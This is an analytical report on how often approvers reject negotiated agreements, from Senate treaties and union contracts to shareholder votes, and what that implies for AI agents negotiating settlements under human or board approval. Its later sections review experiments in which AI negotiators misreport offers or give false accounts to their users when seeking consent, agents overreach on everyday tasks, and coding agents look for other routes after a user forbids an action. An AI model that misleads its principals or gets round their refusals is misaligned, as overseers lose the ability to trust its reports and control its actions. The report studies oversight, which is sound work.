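A president accepted the Paris Agreement on his own authority, and his successor could withdraw from it the same way. Under article 28, a country can't give notice until three years after the agreement takes effect for it, and then has to wait another year, so the first American withdrawal, under President Donald Trump, took effect only on 4 November 2020. President Joe Biden brought the country back on 19 February 2021, according to a United Nations spokesman quoted by 21st Century Chronicle. Trump gave notice again a week after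 returning to office, and the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d* (2025). No other country has left the agreement, as Schonhardt (2026) points out in *So long, Paris*.

Senate approval does not guarantee that the United States will stay in a treaty. The Senate approved the 1992 climate convention, but Trump announced in January 2026 that the United States would leave it, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7*, 2026). Canada also ratified Kyoto and then withdrew from it. A vote of 67 senators would probably have made the Paris Agreement harder to abandon, because it would have shown support in both parties, but the agreement would have had to be different to win those votes.

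Firms can rely on the courts to hold a successor to a deal. Two states that let their AI agents settle disputes under a president's existing powers would have no such protection, so each would have to consider whether the other's next leader would keep the deal.

At the end of 2026, the United States is outside the Paris Agreement and will leave the convention in less than three months. It sent no official delegation to November's climate conference in Antalya, Turkey. Volcovici (2026) reported in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* that Democratic politicians who had just won the congressional elections went anyway and promised that the country would rejoin the Paris Agreement "with humility". A future president may find that harder than Biden did, because only members of the convention can join the agreement, and lawyers disagree about whether rejoining the convention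 would require another Senate vote.

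## How often approval fails

Approvers accept most of the agreements that negotiators bring them, and failures like Versailles and Kyoto are famous partly because they are unusual. A low refusal rate can mean that approvers are easy to please, that negotiators know what approvers want, or that doubtful agreements never come to a vote.

### Treaties in the US Senate

By 1999 the U.S. Senate had approved 1,523 treaties and rejected 21, according to the National Archives' *Panama Canal Treaty*. That is about one rejection in every 74 decisions.

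The count leaves out treaties the Senate never decided on. *An Empirical Look at U.S. Treaty Practice* (Buys 2014) counted 372 multilateral treaties that the United States joined between 1961 and 2009, and 22 more that presidents had recommended but that were still waiting in the Senate. On those figures, about 6 percent stalled, roughly four times the share that senators voted down. The comparison is loose because the two counts cover different periods and Buys excludes treaties between two countries. It also leaves out treaties like Kyoto, which no president submitted to the Senate.

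The Senate usually blocks treaties by stalling. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), senators almost always avoid voting a treaty down, because a defeat would embarrass the American negotiators and make the country look divided. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is an example. President Nixon sent it to the Senate in 1971, but the State Department and the Foreign Relations Committee could not agree on conditions, and the United States has still not ratified it.

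The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear test explosions, did get a vote. Bill Clinton submitted it in September 1997, and Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, held it there for two years. Democrats demanded action, and on 1 October 1999 the Senate agreed to take up the treaty a week later. Clinton saw that he would lose and asked for a postponement, but did not get one. On 13 October, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against, mostly on party lines. It was the first security treaty the Senate had defeated since Versailles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*.

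Other treaties fail even though most senators support them. In December 2012, senators voted 61 to 38 for a convention on the rights of people with disabilities, five votes short of two-thirds, according to the Senate's list of *Treaties with Floor Status Actions in the Current Congress*.

Approval may also come with conditions. Buys found that the United States attached reservations or similar statements to 11 or 12 percent of the multilateral treaties it joined in the 1960s and 1970s, and to 34 percent in the 2000s. Most of these probably did not reopen negotiations, since the Senate usually defeats reservations that would really change a treaty's obligations.

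Presidents can also avoid the Senate, as Obama did with the Paris Agreement. Between 1980 and 2000 the United States concluded 375 treaties with the Senate's consent and 2,744 other binding agreements. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) argues that nonbinding agreements are now overshadowing both kinds. The Senate's refusal rate therefore covers only a small and shrinking group of agreements that presidents chose, or felt obliged, to submit.

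### Union members and their negotiators

Union members reject agreements more often than senators do. The best count comes from a 1967 speech, *Refusals to Ratify Contracts* (Simkin, 1967), by William Simkin, who directed the US Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service. In disputes where a federal mediator sat at the bargaining table, members rejected at least one tentative agreement in 8.7 percent of cases in the 1964 fiscal year, and the share rose every year to 14.2 percent in 1967.

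These were the hardest negotiations in the country, and Simkin warned that the rate for all negotiations would be much lower. Mediators followed another 12,000 to 14,000 cases a year without attending the talks. If members rejected no settlements in those cases, including them would lower the 1967 rate to about 5 percent. The sample also overrepresents rejections because, in 31 percent of those that mediators described in detail, the parties called in the mediator only after members had voted no.

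Most of the 1,937 cases Simkin studied from 1965 to 1967 involved union members turning down what their leaders had negotiated. Some aspect of wages played a part in 84 percent of rejections, according to Simkin. Congress had expected leaders to reject offers that members would accept. A 1947 law told the service to encourage secret ballots on employers' last offers, partly because many people believed that members were more moderate than their leaders.

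Bargaining usually continued after members rejected a settlement. In 62 percent of the cases there was no strike, and members later accepted the same settlement or a modified one. In 79 percent, they rejected only one agreement before accepting another. But Simkin calculated that 507 strikes would not have happened if members had accepted their negotiators' agreements.

There seems to be no comparable national count for recent years. Jacobin's *What to Do When Your Union Contract Is Voted Down* (2026) describes a meeting in December 2022 at which executives of large, long-unionised companies complained that members kept voting agreements down, sometimes several times. That autumn, members of four of the 12 American rail unions had rejected agreements that the Biden administration helped to broker. The other eight ratified theirs, according to the Association of American Railroads' *Majority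 of Rail Labor Unions Ratify Negotiated Contracts*. Congress then imposed the rejected terms by law to prevent a stoppage that might have cost the economy 2 billion dollars a day, according to Supply Chain Dive. In May 2026, more than 65 percent of voting locomotive engineers at the railway CPKC rejected a proposed contract, on a turnout of 71 percent, their union, BLET (2026), reported. Such cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because routine ratifications rarely get press coverage.

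### Boeing, 2024

In September 2024, Boeing and the machinists' union reached a tentative agreement for about 33,000 workers, most of them in the Seattle area. The union's negotiators recommended it, but members, who still resented giving up their traditional pensions in a 2014 contract, rejected it almost unanimously. They went on strike on 13 September.

| Date in 2024 | Pay rise over four years | Signing bonus | Result |
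|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | 25% | $3,000 | 94.6% voted against |
| 23 September | 30% | $6,000 | Union declined to hold a vote |
| 23 October | 35% | $7,000 | 64% voted against |
| 4 November | 38% | $12,000 | 59% voted in favour |

Boeing called its second offer "best and final" and announced it without bargaining, so the union refused to put it to a member vote. The company withdrew that offer in October after talks with a federal mediator failed, and then made two better ones. The final contract raised wages by almost 44 percent with compounding, but did not restore the pension.

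The strike lasted 53 days and stopped production of the 737, Boeing's best-selling aircraft. The ratings agency S&P estimated that it cost the company more than 1 billion dollars a month. An average machinist earned about 75,600 dollars a year and so lost about 11,000 dollars in wages, and Boeing stopped paying for strikers' health insurance at the end of September. But the signing bonus was 9,000 dollars higher than in the first offer, and the extra 13 percentage points in raises were worth roughly 10,000 dollars a year by the contract's last year. Machinists who kept their jobs probably gained more than they lost by refusing the first offer.

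This makes it hard to see a failed vote as a failure of the process. The members used their vote to send an offer back for improvement, much as the patient approver does in Humphreys's model. But this was an expensive way to find out what they would accept. If both sides had known in September that 38 percent would pass, they could have signed then and avoided the strike.

### Shareholders and boards

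Shareholders hardly ever vote down a deal that their directors recommend. When they do, the price has usually become unattractive since the deal was agreed. In July 2021 the video-call company Zoom agreed to buy Five9, which makes call-centre software, for about 14.7 billion dollars in Zoom shares. Zoom's share price then fell, which made the offer worth less, and Five9's shareholders rejected it that September.

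If B's directors reject a 50 million dollar settlement that the firm's lawyers have negotiated, there is normally no public record. There is therefore no good figure for how often boards refuse settlements, though boards are the approvers that most resemble the one in the lawsuit.

Merger contracts show how firms price the risk of failure. A *break fee* is what the company being bought owes the buyer if the deal collapses for certain reasons, typically because that company's board accepts a better offer. In large American mergers the fee is often around 3 percent of the price. If shareholders vote no and no rival bidder appears, the company often owes only the buyer's expenses or nothing. Buyers sometimes agree to pay a fee themselves, usually in case regulators object. Adobe, for example, paid the design-software company Figma 1 billion dollars in December 2023 after abandoning the purchase.

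The fees are small because a large one would pressure shareholders to approve the deal. In 1997 a shareholder of Bell Atlantic, a telephone company, argued that the 550 million dollars the company would owe if it failed to merge with its rival NYNEX coerced the voters. Delaware's supreme court upheld the fee, which was about 2 percent of Bell Atlantic's market value. The 20 million dollar refusal fee considered earlier for B's board would be 40 percent of the settlement. At 3 percent, B would owe A 1.5 million dollars, which would cover little of A's 20 million dollar loss.

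### A referendum and a trade agreement

Colombia's government and the FARC guerrillas signed a peace agreement on 26 September 2016, after four years of talks and half a century of war. President Juan Manuel Santos did not have to hold a referendum on it but had promised one. Polls predicted that it would pass easily. On 2 October, 50.2 percent voted no, a margin of about 54,000 votes out of some 13 million. Fewer than four in ten eligible voters took part.

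The no campaign, led by former president Álvaro Uribe, mainly objected that guerrillas guilty of serious crimes would avoid prison and that the FARC would get guaranteed seats in Congress. The negotiators went back to Havana and produced a new text within six weeks. It required the FARC to hand over its assets to compensate victims and set tighter rules for confining offenders, but kept the guaranteed seats and the alternative to prison. Santos sent this version to Congress, which approved it at the end of November with no votes against because Uribe's party had walked out.

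The ceasefire largely held, so the refusal did much less harm than it could have. It is less clear whether the voters got what they asked for. They won real changes, but the government then sought approval from a friendlier body instead of returning to them, and opponents of the agreement have criticized that decision ever since.

The trade agreement between the European Union and Mercosur, a South American bloc, has by contrast been delayed but not refused. Talks began in 1999 and produced an agreement in principle in 2019, but European governments declined to take it forward, largely because of deforestation. Negotiators concluded a revised version in December 2024. The European Commission planned to sign it in December 2025, but Italy joined France in asking for more time. The Commission then offered farmers earlier access to about 45 billion euros from the next EU budget, Italy agreed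 to the deal, and the two blocs signed on 17 January 2026.

Four days later the European Parliament voted by 334 to 324 to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the agreement was compatible with the EU treaties. Parliament cannot give its consent until the court issues its opinion, which can take well over a year. In February the Commission announced that it would apply the trade provisions provisionally in the meantime. A count of rejected agreements would omit this case, although exporters had waited more than six years since the first announcement.

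### Refusals that never happen

These counts all miss the refusals that negotiators avoid by changing the terms or dropping the deal. Putnam pointed out that negotiators who knew exactly which deals their approvers would accept (the win-sets) would never lose a vote. The refusal rate therefore measures how often negotiators misjudge their approvers, and is a poor measure of how strict the approvers are.

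Suppose firms settle 100 disputes in principle. In 20, the negotiators realise that a board would object, so they drop 8 and renegotiate 12. The boards vote on the remaining 92 and refuse 4 because of something the negotiators missed. The recorded refusal rate is about 4 percent, but the approval requirement changed or stopped 24 of the 100 settlements. If the negotiators had foreseen those 4 objections too, the recorded rate would be zero, the same as for a board that signed everything without reading it.

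One way to tell these cases apart is to compare similar deals that did and did not need a vote. *Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?* (Marco Becht, Andrea Polo and Stefano Rossi, 2016) does this using a former British rule that required listed companies to get shareholders' approval for acquisitions above a certain relative size. Buyers' shareholders gained about 8 cents per dollar when a vote was mandatory and lost money overall when it was not, and the difference also appeared among deals close to the threshold. Shareholders hardly ever voted a deal down, so the most likely explanation is that executives who had to face a vote avoided bad acquisitions or paid less for them.

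This is probably the best evidence that requiring approval can do good even when no one refuses. But it comes from acquisitions by human executives, some of whom like expanding their companies for its own sake, and AI agents may not share that weakness.

### What presidents pay for a yes

Approvers can also agree for a price, and a record of votes does not show it. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, list 15 major arms control agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia signed after 1945. Congress approved 13 of them, the Senate rejected the test ban, and President Carter withdrew one. (Two of the 13 waited 14 and 16 years for their votes.)

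Their explanation is based on what senators can learn from a president's signature. A hawkish president dislikes cutting weapons, so his signature on a treaty suggests that the cuts are safe. A dovish president might want the cuts even if the other side were going to cheat, so senators learn less from his signature. Most senators lack the time to judge for themselves, so they rely on a colleague who knows the subject and is hard to please. That colleague can ask for something in return, usually more military spending in an area that the treaty doesn't limit.

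Kreps and colleagues show with a formal model that an expert senator's endorsement of a treaty can be informative even when everyone knows that the president gave something in return for it. The expert would demand more to endorse an unsafe treaty than a safe one, and the other senators can see what the president gave.

In 1972 the Senate approved Richard Nixon's Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2. Nixon had promised the military chiefs new submarines and bombers, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said that the administration was "determined to do" this anyway. Jimmy Carter signed a successor agreement, SALT II, in 1979 and needed the support of Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat who wanted the defence budget to grow by at least 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. Carter had requested 3 percent, but on 12 December he gave in to about 4 percent. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan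 two weeks later, and no increase could then have saved the treaty.

The second pair is closer in content. The Senate approved George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia with no votes against. Barack Obama's New START had fairly similar limits, and the Senate approved it in 2010 by 71 to 26, six votes more than it needed. Obama had promised about 85 billion dollars over ten years to modernise the nuclear arsenal. Much of this was meant to win over Jon Kyl, a Republican senator, but he withdrew his support anyway, and the White House had to find another endorser, Bob Corker.

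The 85 billion dollars overstates what ratification cost, since Obama agreed that some modernisation was necessary. Relations with Russia had also worsened since 2002, and four treaties are a small sample. But the argument fits the cases well, and it qualifies Schelling's claim that a tough approver gets better terms from the other side. Here the president made concessions at home, and Moscow does not seem to have objected to the extra American spending.

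### Carrying the rates over to AI settlements

Refusal rates range from almost zero among shareholders to one in seven in the hardest union negotiations, and none of these figures is a forecast for AI agents. The difference depends mostly on how well negotiators know their approvers. Boeing's negotiators had to guess the wishes of 33,000 people. An agent that can privately ask a board of ten should do better if it asks, but Liu's benchmark gives some reason to doubt that it will. Refusals would probably be most common in the first years, while agents know little about a board's unwritten preferences and directors do not yet trust them.

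The consequences of a refusal vary just as much. Employers and unions have to keep working together, so union members who reject a contract usually get another offer. The Senate has not taken up the test ban treaty again since rejecting it 27 years ago. Firms in a lawsuit can keep negotiating until the verdict, but two states with no other dealings may not get a second chance.

None of the rates measures how often approvers reject bad settlements or how often they reject good ones, and both determine whether the benefits of approval outweigh its drawbacks. The Boeing members seem to have been right to refuse, but the strikers in some of Simkin's 507 cases may well have been wrong.

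The arms treaties suggest that the board learns little from the recommendation of an agent that tends to accept too readily, because such an agent is like a dovish president. The directors would learn more from someone who has read the whole record and is known to be hard to please, such as the firm's general counsel. They should also know whether the general counsel got anything for agreeing.

AI negotiators could make it easier to study the deals that negotiators give up because they expect a refusal, which humans seldom write down. A's agent could log every set of terms it turned down for that reason, and the board could review a sample and say which ones it would have accepted. The agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the board should judge the terms and give the explanations little weight.

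## Experiments with people overseeing AI negotiators

Experiments can test whether approvers refuse the right deals, because the experimenter decides in advance what each outcome is worth. Voting records can't show this. Nobody seems to have given a human board a veto over settlements between AI agents and then checked its decisions this way. The closest experiments gave simulated users a veto, let people edit or ignore an AI model's advice, or let agents close deals without asking anyone.

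### A simulated user with a veto

Pan and colleagues, who found that agents bluff about their users' limits, included an approval stage in their negotiations. In five of their seven games, two agents negotiate a price, a rate of pay or the split of 100 dollars. In the other two, they divide several kinds of goods that each side values differently, such as firewood, food and water for a camping trip.

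In half of the 11,200 runs, both agents worked only from written instructions. In the other half, one agent also had a user, played by the model GPT-5.6 Terra. The user gave guidance at the start and answered the agent's questions during the talks. The agent needed the user's consent to accept an offer, and a refusal sent both agents back to bargaining.

The researchers also tried less active users. One gave guidance at the start and from then on told the agent to decide for itself. Another, the passive user, only passed on the facts that an agent without a user would have found in its instructions. Both were scripted to say yes to every request for consent, so neither ever refused a deal.

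| User | Change in the user's payoff | Runs in which the agent misled or wrongly pressured its user |
|---|---|---|
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |
| Guidance at the start only | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% |

Users who only signed the agreement added nothing, and users who couldn't refuse one still got about half of the full gain. In a further test on four of the models, Pan and colleagues kept the active user but removed the consent stage. The user's side still earned 22.5 percent more than it did without a user, compared with 24.0 percent more when consent was required, so the right to refuse added almost nothing to the gain from the user's guidance.

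This counts against the claim that requiring approval brings leverage, but only when the approver is undemanding. The researchers told the simulated users not to treat targets as fixed limits or refuse a deal merely for missing one. These users therefore resembled a board that would take 36 million dollars rather than go to trial, and theory predicts that requiring such a board's approval adds little leverage. The opposing agent's instructions also seem not to have mentioned in advance that a user would vote, and Schelling's argument requires the other side to know about the constraint.

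The users seem to have helped mainly by getting their agents to hold out. Agents with a user made 5.0 offers per negotiation, compared with 2.9 for agents without one, and made smaller concessions. The user's side earned 35.8 percent more in the sale of a single widget and 25.9 percent more in the split of 100 dollars. Users made no significant difference in the two games about dividing several goods, where both sides can gain by trading away what they value less.

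If both firms in a lawsuit coached their agents like this, they would presumably cancel out much of each other's advantage, because a settlement over price alone only divides a fixed saving.

### What agents tell their approvers

An approver relies on the agent for an account of the talks. Pan and colleagues count an agent as misreporting if it tells its user something that the record contradicts or leaves out an important alternative. Agents misreported in 13 percent of runs across the eight models, but the rate varied widely among them. It was 1.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra, about 15 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 46 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

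In one run, two agents were dividing books, hats and a ball. The other side offered the user both hats, but the user's agent reported the offer as both hats and the ball. The user told it to accept. The software then attached the exact terms to the request for consent, and the agent insisted that those terms were wrong and its own version was correct. The user saw that the attached terms were worth 6 points instead of 7 and refused. Without the attachment, the user would have approved the deal believing it included the ball.

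In another run, two agents were splitting 100 dollars. One agent's user told it to offer 42 dollars and to accept the other side's demand for 43 only if the other side held firm. The agent accepted 43 without offering 42, then asked for the user's consent, saying that the other side had held firm. The user consented. This time the agent reported the terms accurately but gave a false account of how they were reached.

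The second failure would be harder for a board to catch. Suppose B offers $45 million and A's agent reports that B won't go any higher. The board can check the $45 million against the text, but it can't easily tell whether the agent ever asked for more, which is what it most needs to know when deciding whether to send the offer back.

The approval stage gives agents a chance to mislead users. In the four-model test, agents misled or wrongly pressured their users in 13.4 percent of runs with the consent stage and 4.3 percent without it, probably because agents make many of their false reports when asking for consent. Users who aren't asked for consent can't be misled in this way, but they aren't informed either. Letting users read the agents' conversation didn't make the agents more honest. Agents misled these users in 13.9 percent of runs, and the users earned no more.

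Because misreporting was essentially unrelated to the payoff, it looks more like error than deliberate deception, and a board can't infer from a good result that its agent has been truthful.

These rates are approximate because another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled the transcripts, and its labels agreed closely but imperfectly with one author's on 229 turns. The simulated users are a bigger limitation. They had a formula for the value of every deal, which no director has, and they could still be erratic. In one transcript, a simulated user decided in its private reasoning to consent to a deal, then sent a refusal. The researchers also did not use the strongest OpenAI and Anthropic models available to them as negotiators.

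Asking an agent to assess its own bargaining may not help. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compares pairs of AI agents with pairs of people who had to reach joint decisions involving risk. The agents moved towards their partners about as much as people did, but showed little of the mutual adjustment found between people. Their answers about who was responsible for the outcome had little connection with how much they had compromised. If A's board asked its agent whether A had given up more than B, the board could not put much trust in the reply. It would learn more from a chronological list of every offer, which ordinary software can produce.

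### Advice that people could override

Zhu and colleagues had people play the chip-trading game that Qian and colleagues had used. Each of the 81 groups played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An adviser recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore. A coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. A delegate made the move for the player, who couldn't stop it. Gemini 2.5 Flash powered all three, and players could decline its help on any turn.

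Players preferred the adviser to the delegate, and 21 percent wanted no AI at all, but groups did best with the delegate. Groups without AI captured 54 percent of the possible gains. The delegate raised that figure by about 8 percentage points, the coach by less than 3 and the adviser by less than 1.

The delegate's advantage is uncertain. If the delegate made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. The researchers made three such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the figure to 10 percent, above the usual 5 percent cutoff. The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment, not from random assignment in this one.

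Zhu and colleagues think the adviser helped less because players filtered its advice. Players who asked it for an offer changed 29 percent of its suggestions, and they shrank the trade more often than they enlarged it.

Their figures fit this explanation only in part. Accepted offers made with the adviser's help were worth an average of 3.20 to the two traders together, close to the delegate's 3.29, and there were about as many of them (158 and 160). The gap was in offers that players made by hand, which were worth 3.11 in games with the delegate and 2.68 in games with the adviser. Editing the adviser's suggestions can't have directly lowered the value of offers that didn't use them. Other players may have followed the delegate's example, or the better traders may have chosen to play by hand rather than hand over control.

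Players also had only 60 seconds to make an offer, and the model took more than 10 seconds to respond, so anyone using the adviser had less than 50 seconds to read and judge its suggestion. A board with a week to consider a settlement might well treat advice differently.

Players' decisions to accept or decline an offer are closer to ratification than their own offers are. They used the AI for only about a quarter of these decisions, and less often as the game went on. Players with the coach kept their first answer 96 percent of the time, even when the model recommended the opposite. Approvers who have already made up their minds may therefore ignore a warning. If A's board wants an independent analysis of a settlement, the directors should probably read it before they state their views.

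In the experiment's games with the delegate, players who never used it for their offers each captured slightly more of the possible gains than players who did, 21.8 percent against 20.1 percent. The delegate seems to have created gains without securing a larger share of them for the person it served. The difference is small, and stronger players may have been the ones who declined help. Still, a firm in a lawsuit cares about its own share, and an agent that is good at finding deals won't necessarily get the firm more of the gains.

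These results suggest at most that people pass up some good deals, though a player who proposes a smaller swap hasn't refused a settlement. They don't show how well people spot bad deals, because the researchers didn't plant any.

### Deals that nobody approved

The AI agents in Anthropic's Project Deal traded without consulting the participants they represented or needing anyone's approval. Anthropic says in a footnote that this isn't how it thinks agents should be deployed in the real world. Before trading began, Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they would buy and sell. Each participant then got an agent to trade for them on the company's messaging platform.

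The company ran the market four times in parallel. In the run whose deals were honored, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. Those deals totaled just over 4,000 dollars, and the employees later met to exchange the goods. In two of the other runs, each employee had an even chance of getting the weaker Haiku 4.5 instead, so the company could compare the prices the same item fetched with a stronger and a weaker negotiator.

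Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. A lab-grown ruby sold for $35 with Haiku and $65 with Opus.

People represented by the weaker model, Haiku, mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. When Anthropic showed them the results of all the runs without identifying the models, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 their Haiku run, a split that could easily be chance. Some of those 11 may have had good reasons unrelated to price, such as preferring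 the things they got.

Requiring the owner's approval would have prevented some mistakes. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, which he would surely have noticed if it had asked. As with the forgotten patent claim in the lawsuit, the owner knew something relevant that the agent didn't. But the bicycle's owner would probably have approved its sale for 38 dollars, with no way of knowing that a better agent could get 65. Approval works best against terms that look wrong to the person reading them, and a price that is too low often looks fine.

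Only the repeated runs revealed the missing 27 dollars. A firm could copy the method by having several models bargain with a simulated opponent before the real talks and showing its board the range of results. If most rehearsals ended between 48 and 55 million dollars, A's board would have reason to question a settlement of 40 million. But the rehearsals would depend on guesses about B, and bad guesses could lead the board to refuse a good offer.

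The quality of the negotiator mattered more for leverage than its owner's instructions did. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect, whereas opening guidance from Pan's simulated users raised their payoffs. The employees' advice was often only a sentence or two, and many sellers were competing for the same buyers' money, so holding out may have gained them less. Because the stakes were so low, the price gaps may not carry over to disputes over millions of dollars.

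### How carefully people review requests

Far more evidence exists about people approving what coding agents do than about people approving settlements. Coding agents write and run programs on a user's computer, and many ask permission before each risky step. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless.

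To find out whether people read the requests they were asked to approve, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

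Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, with nothing of their own at risk. But neither fact easily explains the decline over a session, which matches Anthropic's earlier account of approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

People did much better in a study of everyday tasks, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Each of the 113 participants, none of whom had a software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving things like email and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked roughly 60 percent of the excessive ones. An automated reviewer did slightly worse, unlike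 the one in Anthropic's test.

A third group wrote rules in advance, telling the agent to go ahead, to ask, or never to act when it came to spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision. They saw about 11 requests instead of 18, but blocked only about 40 percent of the excessive actions. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

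Yan's result gives some reason to doubt that people will review more carefully if agents ask them less often. Perhaps participants felt safer once they had written rules. But the groups differed in several ways, so the number of requests may not have been the cause. A board that sets limits for its agent might behave similarly, reserving most decisions for itself and then approving the requests its agent sends.

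The gap between the detection rates of 13.6 and 60 percent probably comes more from differences between the tasks than between the people. Yan's participants judged actions described in plain language, such as a payment or a deleted file, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Anthropic's testers had to find a single bad command among many routine ones. In the break-even test for A's board, a detection rate of 13.6 percent would save 136,000 dollars per settlement, less than the 200,000 each review costs. A rate of 60 percent would save 600,000, enough to cover the review and the occasional mistaken refusal.

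Reviewers also do badly when a request doesn't show its consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on people's files, and finds that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do. For example, a one-line command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script.

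Settlements have the same weakness. A clause that releases "B and its affiliates" looks standard, but the affiliates may be listed in an annex. A's directors would have a better chance of catching the patent problem if the request named the subsidiaries and listed the claims A would lose against each. Someone other than the negotiating agent should write that list, because some agents often misreport.

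Claude Code users push back more on larger decisions, rejecting 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of its requests to run a command. Nobody has checked how many of those plans should have been rejected, but users evidently read them. A board that considers a few large settlements a year is in a similar position, while a manager who signs 200 small ones a week is more like Anthropic's testers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make approval decisions, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving instead of growing trust.

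Refusing a request doesn't always settle the matter either. Coding agents typically look for another way to do what a user has just forbidden. One practitioner in that study turned down several requests, after which the agent tried a different approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the original objection. If A's board struck out the release of its patent claim, its agent might propose a promise never to sue over the patent, which would have nearly the same effect. When the board rejects the clause, it should also tell the agent which right it means to keep.
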